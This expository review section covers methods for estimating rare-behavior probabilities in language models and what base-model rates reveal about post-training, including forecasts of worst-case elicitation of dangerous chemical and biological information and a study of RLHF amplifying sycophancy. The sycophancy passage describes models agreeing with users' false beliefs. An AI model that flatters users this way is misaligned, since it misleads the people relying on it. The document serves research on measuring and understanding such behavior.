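### Averages too small to sample

If the behavior's average probability is one in 100 million, sampling one reply to each of a million prompts will probably miss it. Wu and Hilton studied this problem in a setting where they could find the true probabilities by brute force. They used transformer language models with one, two and four layers. Their prompts came from eight artificial distributions that draw each varying token independently. The prompts included random English words, hexadecimal strings, and "He screamed:" followed by fragments in capital letters.

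The behavior was a single output token $t$, and the model always gave its top-scoring token, so the quantity to estimate was

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[z_t(x) > z_i(x) \text{ for all } i \ne t\right].$$

Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution to get reference values. They selected target tokens, usually 256 per distribution, with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimator could use about 65,000 prompts, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

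Two of their estimators search for prompts that produce the target. Both use importance sampling, with weights that correct for a changed distribution of prompts rather than replies.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) starts from the gradient of the target's score, which estimates how much that score would change if a different token stood at each position. Let $g_i(v)$ be the average effect of putting token $v$ at position $i$. The method then draws the token at that position from

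$$q_i(v) \propto D_i(v)\, e^{g_i(v)/\theta},$$

where $D_i$ is the original distribution at that position, and a smaller $\theta$ pushes harder toward the target. It draws a batch of 256 prompts, updates the gradients and repeats this 256 times. Each position has its own separate adjustment, so the method works poorly if the target wins only when two tokens in the prompt match.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the prompt as a whole:

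$$q(x) \propto D(x)\, e^{z_t(x)/\theta}.$$

Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through prompts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to $q$ in the long run. This handles interactions between tokens, but it assumes the walk reaches every important kind of prompt in the available steps. If the walk stays among prompts of one kind, the estimate leaves out the others.

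The third estimator, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), can give an estimate without finding a single prompt that produces the target. It uses the network's final activation, a list of 512 numbers from which the network computes every token's score.

1. Run the model on $n$ random prompts and record the final activations.
2. Rescale ("whiten") them so that every direction has the same spread and no two directions are correlated.
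3. Find the shortest whitened vector for which the target token wins. This is roughly the least unusual activation that would produce the target.
4. Split each recorded activation into the part along that direction and the remainder.
5. Combine the first part from one prompt with the remainder from another, for all $n^2$ pairs, and report the share of combinations in which the target wins.

About 65,000 activations yield 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting the values avoids having to check each combination. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, although whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Its advantage also depends on both parts contributing about equally to producing the target. In that case, it would need roughly 10,000 activations for a probability of $10^{-8}$. If only one part matters, it would need about 100 million, as many as plain sampling.

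Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat{s}$ of a true probability $s$ with the Itakura–Saito loss, $s/\hat{s} - \ln(s/\hat{s}) - 1$. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. These are the average losses over the eight distributions, where lower is better:

| Model | Same guess for every token | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
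| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

The single guess, chosen to minimize the loss, represents plain sampling in the comparison. Both search methods beat QLD on average. A simpler extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score, barely beat the single guess. Wu and Hilton think MHIS does better on the larger models because those models are harder to approximate by adding up each token's separate effect.

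Even the best average here, 1.37, is what one would get if every estimate were too low by a factor of 3.7 or too high by a factor of almost ten. The better search method also varied with the prompts. On the four-layer model, MHIS did better than ITGIS on prompts of the form "A for American R for Return" (0.55 against 2.30) but worse on Spanish text. In a real case, nobody would have the reference values needed to tell which method was more accurate.

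When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more activations, its loss fell but leveled off above that of the search methods, since more data can't correct a false independence assumption. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because search can fail where estimation is easy. For example, it is infeasible to find an input that makes a program output a particular cryptographic hash, but one can estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

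### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Multilevel splitting estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. Let the margin be the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so that the target wins once the margin passes zero. For rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, with $L_0 = -\infty$,

$$\Pr(\text{margin} \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(\text{margin} \ge L_k \mid \text{margin} \ge L_{k-1}).$$

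Suppose that one prompt in ten has a margin of at least −14, one in ten of those reaches −12, and so on in steps of 2 up to zero. Multiplying the eight factors of 0.1 gives a probability of $10^{-8}$. With 1,000 independent samples at each level, the error of the product is about 27%. Plain sampling would need 1.4 billion prompts for the same error.

Samples at the higher levels are hard to get. The adaptive version starts with a population of random points and sets the first level so that a fixed share of them lies above it. It drops the rest and copies the survivors until the population is back to its original size. It then moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that falls below the level, and repeats the process with a higher level. The moves have to spread the copies out, because otherwise the estimate rests on the descendants of a few lucky points.

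*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this procedure to activations on Wu and Hilton's test problems. Activations are easier to move than text because they can change by small amounts. The method, GA-AMLS, first records activations from 65,536 prompts just before the network's last normalization step and whitens them. It then models them with a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails, treating the coordinates as independent. The population has 2,000 points, and about 40% survive each level, so reaching a probability of $10^{-8}$ takes about 20 levels. Between levels, the method tries to move each point 900 times, each time combining a small step toward more typical activations with random noise.

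The result is the probability of the target under the fitted distribution. It matches the probability over real prompts only if the fit is good far out in the tails, where there are few or no recorded activations. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 target tokens from the hexadecimal prompts and the two-layer model. With an ordinary bell curve, about 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. Only one estimate was that low with their default tails, and none were with heavier tails.

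Repeating a run won't reveal this kind of error. In a separate test with five runs per token, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors, so the runs agreed closely even where they were wrong.

### When an estimate is zero

The search methods often found no prompt that produced the target and returned an estimate of exactly zero. The Itakura–Saito loss divides by the estimate, so a zero makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by passing each method's estimates through a fitted curve, $a\hat{s}^c + b$, which turns every zero into $b$. They chose the three constants using the reference values of the other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody has such values in practice, since the method is supposed to find the true probabilities.

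They propose a loss that stays finite:

$$\int_{s}^{\hat{s}} (u - s)(u + \epsilon)^{-\alpha}\, du.$$

The tiny positive number $\epsilon$ keeps the loss finite when a probability is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. The loss is also rescaled so that the same relative error gives about the same loss at every true probability. With $\epsilon$ near zero and $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate 1,000 times too low has a loss of 59, the same as one 1,000 times too high. With $\alpha = 2$, which gives the Itakura–Saito loss when $\epsilon$ is zero, the underestimate has a loss of 992 and the overestimate 5.9.

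The table gives average losses on the same eight distributions, rounded, without any fitted curve.

| Penalty | Model | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ($\alpha = 1.5$) | 1 layer | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| | 2 layers | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 layers | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Underestimates cost more ($\alpha = 2$) | 1 layer | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| | 2 layers | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
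| | 4 layers | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS leads on two of the models and practically ties with QLD on the third. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD leads on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS's errors are centered closer to zero but include some severe underestimates, which dominate its average penalty at $\alpha = 2$.

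In a base-rate study, researchers should put the larger penalty on errors that make their argument look stronger than it is. These are underestimates of the base rate if they argue that post-training created a behavior, and overestimates if they argue that the base model already had it.

QLD also beats both search methods here, the reverse of what Wu and Hilton found. One reason is that the search methods' zero estimates are now penalized in full. With equal penalties, a zero for a token whose true probability is $10^{-7}$ incurs a loss of about 330. That figure depends on $\epsilon$, which the researcher chooses, so the search methods' losses are partly a matter of convention. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's estimates.

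GA-AMLS's lead over QLD is less certain than it looks in the table. A token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference prompts, so its reference value has an error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at equal penalties. GA-AMLS also takes about seven minutes per token on the two-layer model, compared with just over a second for QLD.

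### From one token to a base model's reply

All the evidence for QLD and GA-AMLS comes from transformers with one to four layers and from single-token behaviors. The base models in earlier sections have dozens of layers, and a refusal or a worked solution can run to thousands of tokens. Parulekar and Liu say their results are untested at modern scale.

Always taking the top-scoring token also causes part of the difficulty in these tests. At a temperature of 1, a base model gives every token some probability on every prompt, so the average probability of opening with "Sorry" over 65,000 prompts is never zero. That average may still be far too low if the true average depends on a few prompts that the sample missed.

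The search methods are easier to extend to whole replies. This would require a realistic distribution of prompts whose probabilities can be computed, and Wu and Hilton suggest using the output of a separate generative model. It would also require a score to steer the search, such as the probability that the base model gives to a typical refusal opening. The base model would then write a full reply to each prompt, the behavior test would judge it, and the result would be multiplied by the prompt's weight. In principle, the estimate would remain unbiased if the search can reach every relevant prompt and the weights are exact. This approach assumes that a search steered by one opening also finds the prompts that lead to differently worded refusals, which has not been tested.

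QLD and GA-AMLS would need a larger change. For a single token, the scores determine exactly which final activations produce it. A multi-token reply has a new activation at every step, and each one depends on the tokens already sampled. One could train a classifier to predict a refusal from the activation at the end of the prompt, but its mistakes on rare activations would cause errors in the estimate.

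QLD would still assume independence between its two parts in a much larger network, and GA-AMLS would still assume that its fitted tails are right. Both also construct activations that may not correspond to any prompt, and a "refusal" found at such an activation is not evidence of what the model does with text. Splitting can avoid this by working on the text itself. The weighted ensemble method from the previous section splits partial replies. Parulekar and Liu describe the approach of Dorman and colleagues as a random walk over whole completions, which requires generating full texts repeatedly.

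### Forecasting the most susceptible prompt

Jones and colleagues ask a different question, which is how high the behavior probability will be on the worst of many prompts, given measurements on a few. They measure $s_p(x)$ for each prompt in a small set and convert it to a score,

$$\psi(x) = -\ln\left(-\ln s_p(x)\right),$$

which rises with the probability, from −2.6 at one in a million to 0.37 at one half. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, identifies three possible patterns for such maxima under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that $\psi$ follows the one called Gumbel. In that case, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above a high value $v$ falls along a straight line:

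$$\ln \Pr\left(\psi(x) > v\right) \approx a v + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the small set, extend it to a share of $1/n$, and convert the score at that point back into a probability, which is the forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts.

For example, suppose the tenth-highest probability in a set of 1,000 prompts is $10^{-6}$ and the highest is $10^{-4}$. If the line passes through both points, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln s_p(x)$ by two thirds. The forecast probability for the worst prompt is then 0.2% among 10,000 prompts, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

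The same line also gives the share of prompts above any chosen threshold, which is the share in the accessible set $A_\epsilon$ when the threshold is $\epsilon$. Combined with the measured probabilities, it gives the chance of at least one occurrence when the model replies once to each of $n$ prompts:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - s_p(x_i)\right).$$

This chance can be high even if no single prompt is risky. With a million prompts, each with a probability of 2 in a million, it is 86%.

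Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 substances. The researchers used small sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the small set. The errors below are average absolute errors in powers of ten.

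| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

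Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence or a keyword within it, not of the whole behavior. The published error for the worst prompt pools results from the two base models and the two chat models, so it doesn't show how well the method works on base models alone.

A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring the probability of a real behavior. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies to each request and counted those that contained a keyword anywhere. The average error in forecasting the worst prompt's rate fell to 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest rate in the small set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. The larger sets in this test had at most 10,000 prompts, and a behavior must be fairly common to show up in a few hundred replies.

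To apply the method to a base model's multi-token behavior, one would measure each prompt's rate by sampling whole replies at a temperature of 1 and checking them with a behavior test instead of the keyword. Rare behaviors would require many samples. At rates around 2 in 10,000, sampling 10,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts would take 10 million replies and yield only about two hits per prompt. A prompt with no hits has no usable score, and the fit needs ten prompts with usable scores.

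Noise in the measured rates also makes the forecast too high. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have a true rate of 0.0002. By chance, the prompt with the most hits will have about eight in 10,000 replies, and the prompt ranked tenth will have about six. Extending a line through those two points gives a rate of about 0.0018 for the worst of a million prompts, nine times the true value. Sampling the top ten prompts again and using only the new replies would reveal the error, because the measured rates would fall to about 0.0002.

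Importance sampling could reduce the computation needed, as Jones and colleagues suggest. But a proposal distribution that misses some of the base model's refusals on some prompts could change which prompts appear in the top ten, and therefore the slope of the line.

The main untested assumption is that a base model's behavior rates on ordinary prompts follow the same straight line. They may not if the behavior depends on a rare kind of prompt. In the concentrated version of the running example, one request in 4,000 has a refusal rate of 80%, and a set of 1,000 requests has a 78% chance of containing none of them. If a set contained none, the ten highest scores would all come from other requests, even if those had small positive refusal rates instead of zero, and the line would be fitted without any data from the requests that the model usually refuses.

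## What a base probability says about what training did

Suppose one of these methods has correctly estimated that the base model in the running example refuses 2 times in 10,000, while the post-trained model refuses 90% of the time. We might be inclined to conclude that post-training amplified a tendency the base model already had. If the base rate had been one in a billion, we might instead be inclined to conclude that post-training created the tendency.

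Saying that training "amplified" refusals can mean just that the post-trained model refuses more often than the base model on the same prompt with the same sampling settings. It can also mean that training reinforced the base model's occasional refusals. Comparing the two rates can't establish this causal claim, since the same training might have reached 90% from a far lower starting point.

### Counting occurrences

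The best argument for the causal claim is about exploration. When reinforcement learning scores only finished answers, the model must write a refusal before the scorer can reward one. If training draws $M$ answers (rollouts) and the model's probability of refusing stays near $q$, the expected number of refusals is about $Mq$ and the chance of seeing none is about $e^{-Mq}$.

If the base model refuses in 2 of every 10,000 rollouts, a training run of a million rollouts would contain about 200 refusals to reinforce. At a rate of one in a billion, 99.9% of such runs would contain none. If the refusal rate still rose to 90%, something other than the reward on finished refusals must have raised it first.

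Training can sample a behavior only in rollouts where the prompt might elicit it. A run with 500 updates, 128 prompts per update and 16 answers per prompt draws about a million rollouts. If one prompt in 100 is a request that the model might refuse, only about 10,000 rollouts are relevant. If the model refuses such requests with a probability of 1 in 5,000, those rollouts would contain two refusals on average, with a 14% chance of none.

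The rate also has to be measured at the checkpoint where reinforcement learning started, with the temperature and truncation used in training. That checkpoint often isn't the base model, because many developers do supervised fine-tuning first. If fine-tuning had already raised the refusal rate from 0.0002 to 0.3, the million rollouts would contain about 300,000 refusals, and the base rate would be little use for estimating how many refusals reinforcement learning could act on.

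Even 200 occurrences only give training a chance to change how often the model refuses. Under GRPO, one refusal grouped with 15 compliant answers becomes more likely if it scores above them and less likely if it scores below them. If all 16 answers get the same score, nothing changes. A base rate of 2 in 10,000 is therefore as compatible with training that eliminates refusals as with training that makes them routine.

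### Other ways for a rare behavior to grow

Demonstrations avoid the exploration problem entirely, because in supervised fine-tuning someone else has already written the refusal. A simplified model with one adjustable score $\theta$ shows how much this matters. Let the refusal probability be $q = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, and let the reward be 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then $q$, and the two kinds of training push $\theta$ upward in proportion to

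$$\frac{dq}{d\theta} = q(1-q) \quad \text{(reward)}, \qquad \frac{d \ln q}{d\theta} = 1 - q \quad \text{(demonstration)}.$$

At $q = 0.0002$, the push from a demonstrated refusal is 5,000 times the average push from a rollout. The demonstration's push would be practically the same size if $q$ were one in a billion. If the fine-tuning data contained refusals, they may have produced the post-trained model's behavior whether or not the base model ever refused.

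Partial credit also weakens the argument. Suppose a behavior needs two steps, each with a probability of about 1 in 32,000, so the complete behavior has a probability of one in a billion. If the scorer rewards the first step alone, a million rollouts will contain that step about 30 times. Once training has made it appear in half of all rollouts, the complete behavior appears about once in 63,000, or 16 times in the next million. The estimate of one in a billion was accurate for the base model, but training sampled the complete behavior from a later model.

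This can happen even if no one designs the partial credit. The first step might become common because it helps on easier problems, where it earns the full reward by itself. The relevant probability is then that of the next step under the current model, which changes throughout training and can't be measured on the base model.

Training on other prompts can have the same effect, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. In the Goodfire test described earlier, a small OLMo model began to comply occasionally with a harmful request during RLVR. The program that scores responses in RLVR is unlikely to have rewarded that compliance, so the change more likely spread from training on other tasks.

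To first order, a gradient step on one prompt changes the log-probability of an answer to another prompt by the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. A behavior can therefore become more likely on a prompt that never appeared in training, if the behavior's gradient points the same way as those of the rewarded answers.

Someone with the training logs could test the causal claim directly by counting the rollouts that showed the behavior and checking whether they scored above their group's average. A stronger test would be to repeat the run with those rollouts removed from the updates. If the behavior still grew as much, those rollouts weren't necessary for the increase.

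### Changing the starting rate on purpose

Comparing different behaviors can't isolate the effect of the base rate, because rare behaviors also tend to be hard. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues instead changed the starting rate of a single behavior, producing an exact line about life and a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to write the line more often and another to avoid it, and left a third unchanged. Then they ran reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, given only for answers containing the complete line.

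The table gives the percentage of answers with the line before and after that training, measured on 10,000 samples.

| Model | Fine-tuned toward the line | Unmodified | Fine-tuned away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75 → 99.6 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04 → 98.7 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96 → 92.5 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

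The unmodified Qwen2-7B, starting at 3.5%, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the line almost perfectly. Qwen3-1.7B started near 0.5%, and its rate had risen twentyfold, to 10%, in Clay and colleagues' final measurement, although they say it "failed entirely". The two models also differ in size and generation, so comparing them doesn't show that there is a threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%. Comparisons within a row are better evidence. The same Qwen3-1.7B reached 98.7% when fine-tuning had first raised its rate to 14%.

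A dense reward gives partial credit. For the film line, it depended on the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the answer into the target. With this reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the sparse reward, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%, compared with 0.71%.

The effect was larger on a 2025 AIME problem that asks for the number of integer solutions to an equation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of 128 samples at the start. Sparse reward raised that to only 10.2%, although Qwen2-7B had learned the film line from a similar starting rate. For dense reward, a judge model gave credit for five steps toward the answer, with more for the later ones, and this raised the rate to 92.2%. Some of the resulting solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference solution.

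In Clay and colleagues' experiment, the behaviors that grew had starting rates of 0.3% to 4%, which a few hundred or a few thousand samples would reveal. Every model that started at a measured zero stayed at zero, even with dense reward. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that a good dense reward can teach behaviors with vanishing support in the base model. A zero in 10,000 samples is compatible with any true rate below about 3 in 10,000, so the running example's rate of 2 in 10,000 falls in the range where the experiment found no learning.

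In one of those failures, the copy fine-tuned away from 117, the right answer to the AIME problem, never gave that answer, but its average dense reward climbed to about 0.6, the most a wrong answer could earn. The model had apparently learned the reasoning without recovering the answer that the earlier fine-tuning had suppressed.

These experiments are very small, covering only one film line and one math problem. The researchers already knew the math problem's solution when they wrote its dense reward, so the milestones they rewarded gave the model information from that solution. No one could write the same list of milestones for a problem that nobody has solved.

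### The coverage principle

A theoretical literature treats the exploration argument under the name of coverage, meaning how much probability a model gives to the answers one hopes to get from it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile. If $\pi$ is the distribution whose answers one wants and $p$ is the model one has, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, p) = \Pr_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

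The coverage profile, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, is the share of the wanted answers that are at least $N$ times less probable under the model than under $\pi$, so a low value means good coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to succeed. The shortfall in reward after about $N$ draws is roughly $\mathrm{Cov}_N$.

The paper's main result explains why pretraining tends to produce good coverage. Pretraining maximizes the average log-probability of the data, and a few badly predicted texts can sharply lower that average. For example, an event that happens once in 10,000 times may be missing from a training set of 1,000 examples. A model that matches the observed frequencies then gives the event zero probability. Its KL divergence from the true distribution is infinite, but it leaves only 0.01% of cases uncovered.

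The theorem generalizes this. For a model fitted by maximum likelihood to $n$ examples, with high probability,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{C_{\text{fine}}}{\ln N} + C_{\text{coarse}}.$$

Both constants measure how many distinguishable models the learner had to choose among, relative to $n$. The first counts models that differ slightly, while the second counts only those that differ by large factors. Neither depends explicitly on text length, but the KL divergence can grow in proportion to it, so coverage can become good while the KL divergence is still large. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage better predicted pass@$N$ at large $N$.

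The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true data distribution. Its relevance to a task also depends on good answers having reasonable probability in the pretraining data. For reinforcement learning, Chen, Huang and colleagues say that nobody knows the minimal conditions.

For a base-rate study, the definition is also too strict, because it compares the probabilities of whole texts. The typical refusal in the running example is 8 billion times more probable under the post-trained model than under the base model, so it counts as uncovered for any practical $N$. But choosing from about 11,500 base samples with a scorer that prefers refusals would match the post-trained model's refusal rate. The proof that coverage is necessary must therefore concern rewards that can single out particular texts. Chen, Huang and colleagues describe a looser version for reasoning tasks that compares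 only the probabilities of final answers. The equivalent here is the ratio of the two models' refusal rates, 4,500.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a version of the exploration argument for a simplified class of models. They count the answers that someone has to grade separately from those that the model has to generate. A well-designed algorithm can learn from few grades even if the base model gives good answers little probability. But any algorithm that works by sampling from the model must generate a number of answers that grows with the largest ratio between the best policy's probabilities and the base model's.

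Exploring in smaller steps can reduce the work required. Under additional assumptions, Foster and colleagues replace the ratio for whole texts with the ratio for single tokens. In the running example's refusal, the post-trained model gives each of the six disputed tokens 45 times the base model's probability. The ratio for the whole text is $45^6$, about 8 billion, but no single token's ratio exceeds 45.

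### Sampled, rewarded and still not learned

A model can sometimes solve a problem during training and still not get better at it. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found many such problems. They trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on math problems and looked at the hard ones, which a model solved less than 10% of the time at the start. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one rewarded answer during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce noise, they counted only problems that behaved this way in three separate runs.

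Between 17% and 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable in this sense, while between 14% and 32% were learned in all three runs. The unlearnable problems still lagged when Chen, He and Zhao made every group of eight answers contain exactly one correct answer, reusing earlier answers where necessary. They also tried groups of 64 and supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from another model.

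The correct answers to unlearnable problems had about the same log-probability under the initial model as the correct answers to other problems, so a teacher-forcing score would not have identified the unlearnable ones in advance. The gradients for easy problems pointed in similar directions, but those for unlearnable problems resembled neither one another nor the gradients for other problems. By the dot-product rule above, training on the other problems therefore helps little with the unlearnable ones.

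Chen, He and Zhao attribute this to flawed internal representations. They also found that correct answers to these problems often rested on incoherent or wrong reasoning. A simpler explanation for part of the result may therefore be that reinforcing a lucky guess doesn't teach a method. If so, the base model's probability of solving such a problem with sound reasoning may be far below its measured rate of correct answers.

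### Predicting which problems improve

A base rate might still be a useful forecast, even if it can't establish a cause. Duan (2026) tested this in *What Will Post-Training Fix?* on 18 training runs, mostly public models from different groups. Eight started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The first is a distilled model and the second had extra pretraining on mathematics, so both are best treated as reference checkpoints.

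Duan sampled each reference checkpoint up to 256 times per contest problem and each trained model 64 times. The main analysis covers problems the checkpoint solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of its samples, which left 156 problems for the first checkpoint and 249 for the second. The outcome, called the gain, is the trained model's success rate minus the checkpoint's.

A weak forecast could mean that the predictor is poor or that gains are mostly random. To distinguish these explanations, Duan split the runs into two halves, averaged the gains within each half and measured how well the halves agreed across problems. A standard formula converts this agreement into the reliability $R$ of the average over all runs. The noise ceiling, $\sqrt{R}$, is the highest correlation that any predictor can be expected to reach with that average.

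Among runs with no shared lineage, the ceiling was 0.89 for one checkpoint and 0.90 for the other. Two individual runs would correlate well below 0.9, because only 28% and 36% of the variation in a single run's gains was common to all the runs. Averaging over several runs makes that common part stand out. Some of the agreement also came from subtracting the same noisy baseline from every run. With separate baselines, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84, which is still high.

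So which problems improve is fairly predictable in principle, but the checkpoint's own success rate hardly predicts it:

| | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of gain with the checkpoint's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Correlation of gain with a larger related model's success rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling on the same problems, all runs | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Explainable variance captured by the best prior signal or combination | 0.30 | 0.24 |

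The last row is the squared correlation divided by $R$. By the same calculation, the checkpoint's success rate alone accounts for only about 4% and 10% of the explainable variance. The other signals included scores from teacher forcing, such as the log-probability of a correct solution written by the larger model. Combining all of them did no better than the larger model's success rate alone.

The gains of one existing model, which another group had trained from the same checkpoint, predicted a new run's gains better than all the prior signals combined. The correlations averaged 0.52 and 0.34, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the combined signals. But gains from the two checkpoints correlated with each other at only 0.25, so how much a problem improves seems to depend on the checkpoint as well as the problem.

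A study that reports only success rates after training can make the base rate look much more predictive of training's effect than it is. The problems a model solves more often before training tend to be the ones it solves more often afterward, even if it improves no more on them than on others. Across all 156 rarely solved problems, the distilled checkpoint's success rate correlated at 0.57 with success after training but at only 0.14 with the gain.

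Duan excluded problems that the checkpoint never solved, so the study can't test whether some minimum base rate is necessary. Limiting the range to rates below 10% and the noise in measuring such rates both tend to weaken the correlation. The results still count against using the base rate to rank behaviors that are all rare but measurable. In Clay and colleagues' work, training failed when the measured base rate was zero, which suggests that a sparse reward needs some detectable starting rate. Above that level, a higher rate is poor evidence that a behavior will grow more.

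Duan's problems also bear on the counting argument. Duan removed any problem that matched one in six public training sets, so most of the rest probably had no training rollouts. Their success rates still rose, which must have been due to training on other problems. A researcher who multiplied each problem's base rate by its number of rollouts would have predicted no gains.

### Sycophancy and refusal

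Nearly all of this evidence comes from problem-solving tasks, where training rewards correct answers. For a disposition, such as flattering the user or declining requests, the base model often shows the behavior frequently enough that exploration is no obstacle. The effect of training then depends on whether the reward favors or discourages the behavior.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for agreement with a user's false belief. They consider training on a reward $r$ with the usual KL penalty, weighted by $1/\beta$. In the ideal case, the result is

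$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Let $q$ be the starting model's probability of agreeing. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over its agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the others. The change in the probability of agreement is then

$$\frac{q(1-q)(m_1 - m_0)}{q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0}.$$

The sign depends only on whether $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, while the starting rate $q$ affects how far the probability moves. Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of agreement, $q/(1-q)$, by $m_1/m_0$. With a multiplier of 3, a starting rate of 0.02% becomes 0.06%, 30% becomes 56%, and 90% becomes 96%. Going from 2 in 10,000 to 90%, as in the running example, takes a multiplier of 45,000.

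For a right-or-wrong reward, the multiplier is $e^\beta$ on every problem, so in this ideal case the base rate would determine the gain exactly. Among problems with base rates up to 10%, a higher rate would always mean a larger gain, provided the multiplier was below about 85. The correlations Duan measured, 0.19 and 0.29, are much weaker than that. Real runs stop before reaching the ideal result, some drop the KL penalty, and most of Duan's problems were not in the training data. The formula is more useful for explaining what determines the direction of a change than for predicting its size.

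Shapira and colleagues also measured whether agreeing with a user's wrong answer earned a higher reward than correcting it. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models, which predict human preferences. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Best-of-$N$ sampling then made agreement more common on those questions as $N$ grew, and less common on the rest. This result partly follows from the method, which used reward scores both to sort the questions and to select the replies. But the replies used to sort the questions came from a different model than the one sampled, so the difference in reward at least carried over from one model's replies to another's.

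A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point across the full set of questions. That starting point had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't show how often a pretrained model would agree or how much of that tendency remained after fine-tuning.

The base-model experiments described earlier show that base models already refuse some requests, but not how training made refusal more common. If a base model refuses a prompt 48% of the time, multiplying the odds of refusal by about 10 would raise the rate to 90%. Reinforcement learning could do this without an exploration problem, since the model would refuse in about half of its first rollouts. But fine-tuning data often includes written refusals, which could produce the same increase without any rollouts. To tell which was responsible, one would have to measure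 the refusal rate after each training stage and, ideally, repeat the fine-tuning without the written refusals.
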